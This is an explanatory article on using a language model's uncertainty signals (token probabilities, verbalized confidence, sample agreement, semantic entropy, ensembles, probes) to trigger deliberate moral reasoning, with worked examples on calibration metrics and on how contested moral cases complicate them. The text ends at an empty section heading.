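# Model confidence and uncertainty as triggers for deliberate moral reasoning

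## What does it mean to let uncertainty trigger moral deliberation?

A language model can answer a moral question directly, or it can deliberate first, usually by writing out a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning in ordinary text). Deliberation is much slower. *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) measured about 0.15 seconds for a direct answer on one small open model and a median of 30 seconds for the reasoning. A system that can do both needs a rule for choosing between them. One such rule uses the model's own uncertainty, keeping the direct answer when confidence is high and triggering deliberation when it is low.

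Suppose someone asks an assistant whether it was wrong to tell their grandmother that they love the scarf she knitted. The assistant replies at once that the white lie is kind and does no harm, and a page of reasoning would add little. The same person then asks whether to report a close friend, a nurse who has been taking leftover painkillers from the ward but has promised to stop and has two children to support. The assistant can answer this just as quickly and fluently. But loyalty, the promise, the children and the safety of patients support different answers, and telling the story slightly differently might change the assistant's answer.

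An escalation gate is a rule for separating the two situations. The model first produces its fast answer, and the system then computes a score for it. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, define the gate like this:

- if s(x) ≥ τ, accept the fast answer;
- if s(x) < τ, deliberate and use the answer that results.

Here x is the case and τ is a threshold that the operator fixes beforehand. The score s(x) is a confidence signal, meaning any number, computed from the model or stated by it, that should show how likely the answer is to be right. If τ is 0.8, and the scarf question scores 0.97 and the question about the nurse 0.58, the system returns the first answer unchanged and sends the second case to deliberation. The number can come from different sources, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its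 words or the spread of its answers over several tries, but the gate compares it with τ in the same way.

A pure escalation gate triggers deliberation based only on the model's uncertainty, but some proposals also use other signals. *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines uncertainty with features of the question, including the number of people a decision affects. Such a rule could send the nurse's case to deliberation even if the model showed no uncertainty about it.

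Psychologists have a similar picture of human judgment. Dual-process theory distinguishes quick, automatic intuition ("System 1") from slow, effortful reasoning ("System 2"). On one account, people move from the first to the second when they have a weak *feeling of rightness*, the immediate sense of certainty that comes with a first answer. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) studied this feeling with moral dilemmas. Participants gave their first response, rated how certain they had felt on a scale from 1 to 7, then saw the dilemma again and took as long as they liked over a final decision. The weaker the feeling, the longer people spent rethinking and the more often they changed their answer. In both of the paper's studies (150 and 121 participants), each extra point of certainty was associated with about a third lower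 odds of a change. *Metacognition in moral decisions* (Vega, Mata and colleagues, 2021) had found the same pattern. *The Dual Process model* summarises a revised version of the theory, in which deliberation is more likely to overturn an intuition when a rival intuition is about equally strong, which is similar to what a gate does when two verdicts are nearly tied.

This is a weaker precedent for machines than it looks. According to Hu and colleagues, the feeling that an answer is right depends mostly on how easily the answer came to mind and hardly at all on what it was. Vega and colleagues found that extreme judgments came faster and felt more right than moderate ones, whichever moral theory the judgments favoured. Because dilemmas of this kind have no agreed solution, the experiments show that the feeling governs rethinking but not whether it identifies mistakes. It is also unclear how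 often slow thought changes a moral judgment. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports two studies in which time pressure and mental load made no difference to moral judgments. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, reviews the critics of the two-system account and keeps it only as an analogy for fast and slow computation, which is about all the account can support.

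### Calibration and discrimination

A score that shows "how likely the answer is to be right" has to meet two separate demands. Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency. Take all the answers that a model gives at 80% confidence. If 80% of them are right, and the same holds at every other level, the signal is calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

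ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where bin b holds n_b of the N answers, acc(b) is the share of them that are right, and conf(b) is their mean confidence. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its absolute values. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets won. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

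A confidence signal can be well calibrated and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on 80% of cases and attaches 80% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence is useless as a gate, because any threshold up to 0.8 accepts every answer and any threshold above 0.8 sends every answer to deliberation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that predicting the overall accuracy every time pushes ECE towards zero. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, using a model that always reports 0.6.

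The two papers draw different lessons from it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* considers AUROC less useful for deployment, since a ranking does not tell a user what a confidence of 0.7 means. Yona and colleagues want evaluators to prioritize discrimination. Their case is stronger for an escalation gate, which uses the score only to sort cases into two groups, so nobody has to interpret it. Poor scaling is often easy to fix if the score sorts well, but a score that cannot sort cases cannot be fixed, even if it is well scaled.

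### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 moral cases on which informed people would agree about the right answer. (Contested cases need another standard.) Its fast answer is right in 800 of them. A gate sends the 200 cases with the lowest confidence to deliberation, and these include 120 of the 200 errors and 80 right answers. If deliberation corrects 60% of those errors and spoils 5% of those right answers, it fixes 72 cases and spoils 4, raising the number of right answers to 868. The table compares this result with the alternatives.

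| Cases sent to deliberation | Errors among them | Repaired | Spoiled | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| 200 at random | 40 | 24 | 8 | 816 |
| The 200 least confident | 120 | 72 | 4 | 868 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 40 | 880 |
| Exactly the 200 errors | 200 | 120 | 0 | 920 |

Random escalation is the baseline for judging a signal. The last row is an oracle, an imaginary gate that always detects when the fast answer is wrong. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use both comparisons in their tests. The gate gains 68 of the 80 additional right answers that universal deliberation would bring, with a fifth of the deliberation. This does not require an exceptional signal. If the score had only two levels, low for the escalated cases and high for the rest, its AUROC would be 0.75, and Yona and colleagues found that published values for factual question answering cluster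 between 0.70 and 0.85.

The other 80 errors are confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose scores clear the threshold. The procedure accepts them without deliberation, along with 720 right answers. The operator could send these 800 cases to deliberation as well, which would repair 48 answers and spoil 36, a net gain of 12. At the assumed rates, deliberation repairs more answers than it spoils only where more than about 7.7% of fast answers are wrong, and 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. Whether 12 more right answers justify 800 more deliberations depends on the stakes, which a simple count doesn't measure because it treats a mistake about the scarf the same as a mistake about the nurse.

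### Three conditions

The figure of 868 holds only if the signal ranks errors low, the threshold means the same thing across cases and prompts, and deliberation improves the answers that reach it.

The result in the example depends mostly on how well the signal ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. With a signal no better than chance, the 200 escalated cases would include 40 errors and the result would drop to 816. Still, small improvements in ranking help less than one might hope. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71 on a model that was wrong 25% of the time. To bring errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. An escalation gate would deliberate on those right answers instead of withholding them, so the downside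 would mostly be extra time. But the operator could catch the errors the model is most confident about only by escalating nearly everything.

The threshold can fail even when the ranking is sound. In the example, a calibrated two-level signal would give 0.9 to the accepted pile (720 right out of 800) and 0.4 to the escalated one (80 out of 200), and a threshold of 0.8 would separate them. If an overconfident model instead gives the same two piles 0.99 and 0.95, the AUROC is still 0.75, but the ECE rises from zero to 0.18 and the old threshold accepts all 1,000 cases. An operator with labelled cases can restore the original split by moving the threshold to 0.97.

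That remedy works only while scores on new cases follow the same pattern as scores on the labelled ones. If errors about friendship score 0.95 and errors about medicine score 0.99, no single threshold suits both. Changes in the prompt can also make a threshold unreliable. When Ding and colleagues rotated the order in which a prompt listed the options, one model's most probable answer changed at least once on 37.5% of decisions. They warn that a score from a single reading partly reflects an option's position in the list. These problems matter even more when the threshold is based on the stakes. Roitman gives the textbook rule, which is to act when the probability of being right is at least c / (c + b), where c is the harm of acting wrongly and b is the benefit of acting rightly. If the harm of accepting a wrong fast answer is nine times the benefit of accepting a right one, the threshold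 should be 0.9. This calculation is valid only if answers that score 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

Confidence gates are blind to the remaining condition by construction. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best possible rule for passing a case from a cheap classifier to an expensive one, and the result carries over to a model and its deliberating mode. The system should escalate when

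P(deliberated answer is right) − P(fast answer is right) > c

where c is now the cost of deliberating. A confidence gate estimates the second probability and ignores the first. This does no harm when deliberation is equally reliable everywhere, since the least certain cases are then also the ones with most to gain. It does harm when deliberation is good at some kinds of case and poor at others, and when the "right" labels are themselves partly random, because the gate then spends its effort where neither mode can beat chance.

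When Ding and colleagues tested chess puzzles, low confidence correctly flagged poor fast answers, but deliberation did little to fix them. Their gate escalated 97.8% of the puzzles to slower thinking, which raised accuracy only from 40.4% to 45.8%.

Deliberation can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, looked at 379 points where a small reasoning model already had the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Continuing to reason from there lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, close to the 5% in the example. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports a larger loss from long reasoning on hard science questions. The ratio of spoiled to repaired answers rose from 0.28 at a budget of 2,000 tokens (word fragments) to 2.84 at 16,000, and accuracy peaked at around 10,000. It is unclear how general this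 effect is. In six reasoning models, Zhou and colleagues found that declining accuracy curves were explained by which chains of thought were still running, and that the chains that continued held or improved their answers.

The evidence is thinner for moral questions, partly because we need a standard to judge whether deliberation improves an answer. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses the model's own moral judgment as the standard and tests whether the model acts on it under pressure. When Llama-3.1 first reasoned about what was at stake, it put 0.35 less probability on the choice that violated its judgment than it did after a filler task of equal length. The drop was 0.08 for OLMo-3, but the token limit usually cut its reasoning short. These drops are improvements if the models' judgments were sound. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) ran five models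 on 100 moral scenarios with thinking off or minimal, and then with it on. Thinking changed between 1% and 9% of the verdicts, depending on the model, but the scenarios have no answer key, so we can't tell which changes made the verdicts better or worse.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested whether models recognise that a question has no determinate answer. Models did so on 77.1% of trials when answering directly, but on only 62.1% when given the instruction that called for the longest reasoning, while accuracy on control items fell by less than two points. If low confidence in moral cases often indicates a question with no determinate answer, using it to trigger deliberation will apply deliberation to the cases it handles worst.

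## How is a model's uncertainty measured?

*Confidence over Time* (2026) groups the methods for computing a confidence signal into four families. Some use the probabilities the model assigns to its words, some ask the model to state its confidence, some compare repeated answers, and some examine the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers pass on while it processes a text. Ensembles, which compare several networks, are a fifth family.

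Researchers often have to choose a measure by what the model's interface returns rather than by which measure is most accurate. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) names OpenAI, Claude and Bedrock (Amazon's model service) as examples of interfaces that do not return word probabilities. Without those probabilities, researchers can often use only stated confidence and repeated sampling.

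One case can illustrate all the signals. A patient has learned that her illness is terminal and has not said who may be told. Her family asks the doctor what is wrong. Should the doctor tell them?

### Word probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt lists the possible verdicts as lettered options (A for telling the family, B for not telling, C for asking the patient first), a single letter carries the whole verdict. The simplest confidence signal is the probability of the letter that the model chooses. Suppose A gets 0.60, B 0.30 and C 0.10. The top probability is then 0.60. The margin, the gap between the best option and the second best, is 0.30. Entropy uses the whole distribution:

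H = − Σ p(a | x) ln p(a | x)

where a runs over the options. Here it comes to 0.90 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. (Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one nat is 1.44 bits.) Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, 1.10 nats for three options, when all are equally likely. Since it rises with uncertainty, a gate that uses it escalates above the threshold instead of below.

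These three signals require nothing beyond the fast answer. When there are only two options, the choice among them hardly matters, because each depends only on the larger probability and all three rank cases in the same order. With more options, their rankings can differ. A model that puts 0.40 on one verdict and 0.10 on each of six others also has a margin of 0.30, but its entropy is 1.75 nats. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists ignoring everything below the top two options as the limitation of a margin-based score. That may be tolerable for moral cases, since a second look seems most useful when two verdicts are nearly tied.

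A more serious weakness is that the measure depends on which options the prompt offers. If the prompt offered only A and B, and C's probability were divided between them in proportion, the top probability would rise from 0.60 to 0.67 although nothing about the patient had changed. Adding a catch-all option does not easily fix this. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", and both accuracy and calibration fell. Even the largest model tested chose the new option too rarely. Whatever the options, 0.60 is the probability that the model writes "A", and it is also the probability that A is right only if the signal is calibrated.

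Without a menu, the verdict is spread over a sentence. The probability of a whole answer s is the product of the probabilities of its N tokens, each given the tokens before it:

p(s | x) = Π p(s_i | s_<i, x)

Long answers therefore look doubtful just because they are long. If every token has probability 0.9, an answer of five tokens scores 0.59 and an answer of twenty scores 0.12. The usual remedy is to average over the length. Perplexity does this:

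perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(s_i | s_<i, x) )

It is 1.11 for both answers, where 1 would mean complete certainty about every token. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out that this kind of averaging assumes uncertainty does not depend on length, and that it has little theoretical justification, though it works well in practice.

Averaging can also hide uncertainty about the one word that matters. In a twenty-token answer, the token that determines whether the answer says "should" or "should not" might have probability 0.5, while the other nineteen each have probability 0.99. The answer's perplexity would be 1.05, so it would appear more confident than the answer at 1.11, even if that answer varies only in its phrasing.

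Token entropy is similar to perplexity, but it is calculated from the alternatives at each step as well as the token the model chose. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, take the 20 most probable tokens at each position, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, compute the entropy in bits and average over all positions. As with perplexity, averaging hides how uncertain the model was at a decisive word. In their tests, the average separated right from wrong answers in reasoning models but not in Llama 3.3 70B.

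### Asking the model about its answer

P(True) puts the model's answer back to the model. In the procedure of Kadavath and colleagues, the model first answers the question. A second prompt then shows the question with the proposed answer and asks whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability of the token for "true":

P(True) = p("A" | question, proposed answer)

This method takes one extra call with a one-token reply and needs access to that token's probability. Because the second question is always the same, differences in how an answer can be phrased do not distort the score. An extended version samples five answers, shows them all to the model as brainstormed ideas and asks about one of them. This improved results on questions with short answers but helped less on those with long ones.

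The procedure works poorly without examples. Kadavath and colleagues found that scores then bunched around 50%, and that showing the model twenty solved examples improved calibration. Each example needs a label, true or false. An answer key provides the labels for trivia, but in the case of the patient's family, somebody would first have to decide which verdict counts as true, and the score would partly reflect that decision. The model also grades its own answer, so there is no independent check. If it held a mistaken principle about confidentiality, it could reach the wrong verdict and then rate that verdict as true.

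To measure verbalized confidence, the prompt asks the model for an answer and a number, typically from 0 to 100, which the system divides by 100. This method doesn't require the model's token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues report that it uses 1.7 times as many tokens as a plain answer, counting both input and output. A variant that asks for the two most likely answers, with a probability for each, uses 2.3 times as many. This variant has some appeal for moral cases because it makes the model state the competing verdict.

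The confidence levels that models report are coarse. On a set of film-review sentences, the open model Qwen3-32B used only eight different values, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. This limits a gate, because its threshold can only fall between values that occur. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of the answers left the rest 97.9% accurate, but reaching 98% meant moving to the next possible threshold, which set aside 39.7%. The pattern can be more extreme in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions.

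Merdjanovska and colleagues repair the coarseness by looking at the probabilities behind the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits, and the repaired score is the expected value:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is certainly 5, the score is the expected value, 92. This method gave at least 630 distinct values on each dataset tested, and reaching 98% accuracy on the film reviews then required setting aside only 28.1% of the answers. It adds no expense, but it again requires token probabilities, which asking for a stated number was meant to avoid.

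*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the format of the question affects calibration and that prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence. Asking a model how confident it is in a moral verdict is also ambiguous. The question could mean how likely the verdict is to be correct, how likely most people are to share it, or how likely the model is to repeat it, and a reader cannot tell from one number which of these it reflects.

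### Agreement among repeated answers

The last of those readings is one that a system can check directly. It puts the same case to the model K times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and counts how often the most common verdict appears:

agreement = (number of answers with the most common verdict) / K

If six of ten answers recommend telling the family, agreement is 0.6. The method, often called self-consistency, needs only text. Its price is K answers instead of one. For an escalation gate this is less daunting than it sounds, because the repeated answers are fast ones. At the speeds that Ding and colleagues measured, ten direct answers one after another take 1.5 seconds, a twentieth of the median time for deliberation. The price is much higher if each sample includes its own chain of thought. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling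 in Reasoning Models*, studied that setting and found a way to economise. They averaged agreement with the mean stated confidence of the answers in the majority:

combined score = 0.5 × agreement + 0.5 × mean stated confidence

Two samples scored in this way ranked right answers above wrong ones better, on average, than eight samples scored by either signal alone.

Agreement depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. At a temperature of zero the model normally repeats itself and every case scores 1.0, so a threshold chosen at one temperature does not carry over to another. Agreement is also coarse, with at most four possible values for four samples. It reflects only the share of samples that give the most common verdict, so a split of 6 to 4 and a split of 6 to 1, 1, 1 and 1 both score 0.6, although the first is between two verdicts and the second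 is spread over five.

Cacioli reports a near-perfect AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples, but Cacioli's measure counts how many of the ten answers were correct, so computing it requires an answer key, which a deployed system does not have. Agreement, as used here, measures whether the answers match each other, and it can be perfect even when all ten are wrong.

### Semantic entropy

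Verdicts are easy to count when each answer is a letter, but harder to count in free text, because two answers can differ in every word and still mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. Their method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers count as having the same meaning if each entails the other, given the question. A separate, smaller language model judges whether they do.

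The probability of a meaning c is the total probability of the answers that express it, and semantic entropy follows from these totals:

P(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in group c

SE = − Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with the capital of France. If the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, ordinary entropy is 0.94 nats. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

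Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that works on text alone. It replaces the probability of each group with its share of the sampled answers. Suppose that ten sampled answers about the dying patient fall into three groups: six say to tell the family, three say not to, and one says to ask the patient first. Then

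SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

If the system had treated all ten wordings as different answers, the entropy would have been ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The grandmother's scarf case would also have had an entropy of 2.30 nats if the model had phrased its harmless reply in ten different ways. Entropy over wordings would therefore send both cases to deliberation, while semantic entropy is zero for the scarf case.

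The figure of 0.90 depends on how the answers are grouped, which in ethics is partly a moral decision. Asking the patient first means not telling the family yet, so a coarser grouping could merge it with "do not tell". The split becomes 6 to 4 and the entropy 0.67. A finer grouping might divide the six answers in favour of telling into three that would disclose everything and three that would say only that the illness is serious. The groups are then 3, 3, 3 and 1, and the entropy is 1.31. A gate with a threshold of 1 nat would escalate the case under the finest grouping and accept the fast answer under the other two. Farquhar and colleagues had a similar problem with factual answers. Their system separated answers that gave an exact date from answers that gave only the year, and so reported uncertainty where there was probably none that mattered.

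Answers that include reasons are also harder to group by meaning. "Tell them, because they will have to care for her" and "tell them, because she would want it" recommend the same act, but neither implies the other, so strict two-way entailment would put them in separate groups. An operator who wants to measure uncertainty about the verdict should therefore extract the verdict first or ask for short answers. Longer texts need more preparation. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers per question. *SeSE* (2025) notes that this adds assumptions and complexity, and that the computation required grows with the number of samples.

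For a short verdict, most of the computation goes into generating the samples. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough. Each new answer has to be compared with only one member of each existing group, so the patient's case takes at most three comparisons per answer. Ten samples can still miss a minority view. If the model gives a verdict 10% of the time, that verdict will be missing from all ten answers in about 35% of attempts. Kuhn and colleagues reported that the sampling settings had a significant effect, whereas Farquhar and colleagues found their method fairly insensitive to them.

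Semantic entropy, like simple agreement, doesn't detect errors that a model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and they state that it doesn't address consistent errors learned from training. A model that has learned a bad rule about medical secrecy could give the same bad verdict ten times, with an entropy of zero.

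### Ensembles and dropout

Repeated samples come from one network, so they cannot show whether another network, trained just as reasonably, would have answered differently. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a direct way to find out. Train M networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order, then average their predictions:

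p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p_m(y | x)

They recommended five members. Training, storage and running then all cost five times as much, which is prohibitive for most large language models.

Dropout at inference avoids the need to train several full models. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. If the operator leaves it on after training and runs the same case several times, each run uses a slightly different network. This requires control over the model's inner workings and several passes per case. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, it explores only the neighbourhood of a single solution and tends to underestimate uncertainty. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes another alternative, which is to attach several small sets of extra weights to one shared language model. However, ensemble members that share most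 of their weights may differ very little. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the members behaved almost identically in one widely known scheme of this kind.

An ensemble allows a distinction that a single network does not. Its total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and this splits into two parts:

H[average prediction] = average of the members' entropies + mutual information

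The average member entropy measures how uncertain the members are individually. Mutual information, the remainder, measures how much they differ from one another. The first part is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the case or the data and would not be removed by more training. The second is called epistemic uncertainty and comes from what the model has not learned. The table applies the formula to two networks deciding whether to tell the family.

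| Probability each network gives to telling | Total (bits) | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average, 0.5, and the same total uncertainty, one bit, but they describe very different situations. In the first row, both networks give a probability of 0.5. The case may be a real dilemma, or the description may lack a decisive fact, such as whether the patient has agreed that her family may know. Training more networks would not help in either case. Deliberation might help if it reveals which fact to ask about, but a real dilemma has no hidden answer to find.

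In the second row, each network is confident, but they contradict each other. An operator who had deployed only one of them would see a confidence of 0.95, and a gate with a threshold of 0.8 would accept its fast answer, so the verdict would depend on an accident of training. The networks may disagree because neither has learned what settles such cases, in which case better information or careful reasoning could bring them into agreement. Or they may have picked up different moral outlooks, one putting the family first and the other the patient's privacy, and might still disagree even if they had all the facts. Mutual information is 0.71 bits in either case, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

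The third row shows a known weakness of mutual information. These two networks also return opposite verdicts, but with low confidence, and mutual information is almost zero. Gillis and Trappenberg describe how the measure can stay low despite real disagreement when each member spreads its probability widely. In the last row the networks agree, and the ensemble would pass on any mistake they share.

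Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either, depending on the kind of model and the information it receives. For example, one added sentence about the patient's wishes could remove uncertainty that had looked irreducible.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that semantic entropy under a single model is exactly the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and that the epistemic part requires an average over several models. Sampling the first network in the second row many times would give a semantic entropy of only about 0.20 nats, which would not reflect its conflict with the other network.

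### Probes

A probe reads uncertainty from a model's activations. In its simplest form it is a logistic regression, a small classifier that weighs the activations and turns the sum into a probability:

confidence = σ(w · h(x) + b)

Here h(x) is the list of activations at a chosen layer and token, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and b so that the result predicts whether the answer is right. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation to a fast answer. It requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled answers.

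Kadavath and colleagues trained a more ambitious version, called P(IK) for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, recorded how many were correct, and trained the whole model, with an added output, to predict that share from the question alone. This score is available before the model answers, so a gate could use it to skip the fast answer. A probe's performance depends heavily on which layer and token it reads. In Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B, AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.84.

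The weak point of a trained probe is its labels. Farquhar and colleagues found that a probe on the final activations did worse when the questions differed from those in its training data. In ethics the labels must also come from someone's judgments, so a probe trained on one set of annotators predicts agreement with those annotators. Semantic entropy probes, which Ou and colleagues include in their survey, need no answer key because they learn to predict a model's semantic entropy from its activations, but they also miss whatever semantic entropy misses.

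### Choosing among the signals

No single method has proved best in recent comparisons. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming and found that their effectiveness depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Two methods that compare repeated answers pair by pair did best overall. The way methods are scored can also reverse their ranking. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested five signals, and agreement among four samples ranked first or last depending on how the curve was drawn between available thresholds, because that signal offers so few thresholds. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that most of these scores were adopted because they correlated with errors on particular tests, with no guarantee that they will still work after a change of model, prompt or subject. An operator who has used a score on trivia therefore has to test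 it again before using it on ethics.

In the table, a cost of 1 is the cost of the fast answer alone.

| Signal | Cost per case | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, margin, entropy over options | 1 | Token probabilities | Verdicts that are not on the menu |
| Perplexity, token entropy | 1 | Token probabilities | A doubtful verdict inside a fluent sentence |
| P(True) | 1 plus a short call; more with sampled answers | Token probabilities | Errors that the model also approves |
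| Verbalized confidence | About 1.7 | Text only | Differences between cases that all get "95%" |
| Agreement | K, often 4 to 10 | Text only | Errors that the model repeats |
| Semantic entropy | About 10, plus comparisons of meaning | Text only for the counting version | Repeated errors; distinctions lost in grouping |
| Deep ensemble | About 5, and 5 times the training | Ability to train models | Errors that all members share |
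| Dropout at inference | One pass per sample | Model internals | Solutions far from the trained one |
| Probe | About 1, plus training | Activations, usually labels | Cases unlike its training data |

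## What is good calibration when people disagree about the answer?

Measuring calibration requires knowing which answers are right. Trivia questions come with an answer key, but when informed people disagree about a moral case, evaluators first have to decide what "right" means. Their decision can change whether a model counts as well calibrated. The main candidates are the verdict that most people give, the whole distribution of people's verdicts, and the verdict that would survive careful reflection.

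Suppose annotators judge 100 cases with two possible verdicts, and in every case 60% of the annotators choose A. A model picks A every time and gives it a probability of 0.6. All 100 answers fall into one bin, so the ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) is the difference between 0.6 and the share of cases in which A counts as right.

| Standard of correctness | Cases in which A is right | ECE | How the model looks |
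|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 100 | 0.40 | Underconfident |
| A randomly drawn annotator | 60, on average | 0 | Calibrated |
| Reflection, if it favours A in 90 cases | 90 | 0.30 | Underconfident |
| Reflection, if it favours A in 30 cases | 30 | 0.30 | Overconfident |

The model gives the same answers in every row. The zero in the second row leaves out sampling noise. With one random annotator per case, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.04. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, removes this noise by replacing accuracy in the formula with the annotators' share, which makes the result exactly zero.

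The standard also determines what deliberation could achieve. An escalation gate with a threshold of 0.8 would send all 100 cases to deliberation. By majority labels, every fast answer is already right, so deliberation could only lower accuracy. Against a random annotator, A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, so deliberation could not raise accuracy above 60%. Only the reflective standard leaves room for improvement in this example. In the last row, deliberation could correct up to 70 answers.

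### Majority labels

Most test sets use the majority label. It gives one answer per case, needs only a few annotators and lets researchers compute accuracy, ECE and AUROC in the usual way. When annotators differ because some were careless, voting removes the mistakes.

Expected calibration error (ECE), which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, works badly where people genuinely disagree. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, imagine an oracle that knows exactly how people vote on each item. The oracle always picks the majority verdict, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree, and ECE counts the difference as miscalibration. On ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the oracle's ECE was 0.25 (lower is better).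 RoBERTa, a language model that matched the majority on 74% of items, scored 0.14, and a standard correction reduced that to 0.03.

ECE measured against majority labels is working correctly here if the question is which verdict has the most votes. The oracle always identifies that verdict correctly, so a confidence of 0.6 is too low. But an operator who wants contested cases to reach deliberation needs to know whether people disagree about the verdict.

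Training makes the problem worse. The usual loss for a case labelled A is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to A. With majority labels, all 100 cases carry the label A. The loss is 0.51 at p = 0.6, 0.01 at p = 0.99 and zero at p = 1, so training pushes confidence towards certainty. If each label came from a random annotator instead, the expected loss would be

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

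which is lowest at p = 0.6. After training on majority labels, the gate would accept all 100 answers, although 40% of people reject each one. Real models may not go this far, because they can't always tell which side has the majority, and that should hold their confidence down when the vote is nearly even.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, measured the effect for temperature scaling, a correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. In an artificial dataset where annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of points, fitting the constant to majority labels gave 0.62, and any constant below 1 raises the model's confidence. Calibration improved against the majority label, with ECE falling from 0.033 to 0.011, but worsened against a random annotator's label, with ECE rising from 0.063 to 0.096.

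The results on real data are less stark. Two language models tested on ChaosNLI began with an ECE of 0.28 and 0.36 against a random annotator. Fitting to majority labels lowered it to about 0.11 and 0.12, because both models had been overconfident against majority labels as well as individual annotators. Fitting to one randomly chosen annotation per item instead lowered it to about 0.03 for both. The error that remained after majority fitting was largest where annotators disagreed most, which is where a reliable score matters most for a gate.

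### The distribution of human verdicts

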